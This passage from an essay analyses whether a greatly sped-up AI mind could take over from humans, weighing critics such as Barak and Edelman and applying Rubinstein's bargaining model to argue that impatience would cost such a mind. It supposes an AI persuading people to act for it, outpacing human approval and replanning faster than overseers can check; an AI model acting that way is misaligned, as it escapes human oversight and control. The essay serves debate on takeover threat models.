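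This underrates speed. A fast mind would use it to prepare for a meeting or search a thousand pages of rules for a gap, as well as to react quickly. The prediction about persuasion is more relevant, because a mind without a body needs people to act for it. If it can't persuade them to act against their interests, it has to offer them something they want, as Cortés did.

Other critics think that people will hand over power voluntarily. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which doesn't seem normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise some of this pressure. They write that if a human has to approve every action, the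 human usually ends up approving actions without real scrutiny or loses to a less careful competitor. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies are a large part of humanity's initial advantage.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that better thinking brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They doubt plans of the kind they call "3-dimensional chess", which are too deep for people to follow. Such plans work in chess because the rules never change and a player can see the whole board. In politics or business, small surprises add up until even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, much as weather forecasts lose their value after a couple of weeks.

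Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the test scores of Swedish men who joined the army and later entered various professions. Heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors scored 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that long-term leadership depends less on quick and accurate thinking than medicine does. The scores are weak evidence about a fast mind, because the test didn't measure what a company head could do with a thousand extra years to think.

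A fast mind might not need to see far ahead, either. It could make a new plan after every piece of news, so that each plan covered only the period it could predict. At s = 10,000, it could spend a subjective year revising its strategy in less than an hour of real time, while a company might revise its strategy once a year.

Barak and Edelman's best point is that a fast mind would face people with AI tools of their own for engineering, security and analysis. People could use these tools to find gaps in their rules or write fixes for their software. But chess gives a reason for caution. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, until engines improved so much that the human became unnecessary. People who rely on fast tools may have to choose between checking the tools' work and keeping up with their opponent.

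One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one successful deep strategy, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This is a fair criticism of their title, but they claim only that the advantage would be small. A surprise can win a battle, but it is less likely to keep eight billion people from recovering over the following decades.

### The cost of being impatient

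A slow opponent may also be better at waiting. Most people would prefer $100 now to $100 next year. If a fast mind has the same preference over its own subjective years, it will value a reward that is a calendar year away far less than anyone else would.

If the fast mind values a reward 5 per cent less for every subjective year of delay, the reward loses half its value in about 14 subjective years. At a speedup of s = 10,000, those years pass in 12 hours.

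The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how impatience affects bargaining. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide something, and both want to agree sooner rather than later. If offers follow each other quickly, side A receives

A's share = B's discount rate ÷ (A's discount rate + B's discount rate)

The discount rate is how quickly a reward loses value with delay, measured here by the calendar. If both rates are 5 per cent a year, each side gets half. But if the fast mind discounts by 5 per cent per subjective year, its calendar rate is s times as high, and

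fast mind's share = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

| Speedup factor s | Fast mind's share | Its part of a $100 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50 million |
| 10 | 9.1% | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 |

This is an inference from Rubinstein's formula, which he didn't devise for fast minds. It assumes that each side knows how patient the other is and that neither can make a deal with someone else. Allowing a full day between offers makes little difference, because a mind at s = 10,000 would still get less than 0.02 per cent.

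The weak point is the assumption that the mind discounts by subjective time. Someone who wants to leave a forest to their grandchildren doesn't care how long the years feel, and a mind with a similar goal could be as patient as any human. The mind could also slow itself down or switch itself off until the next offer arrived. If it ran at human speed between offers, it would get half the profit instead of a ten-thousandth, but during that time it would think no faster than the people it was bargaining with.
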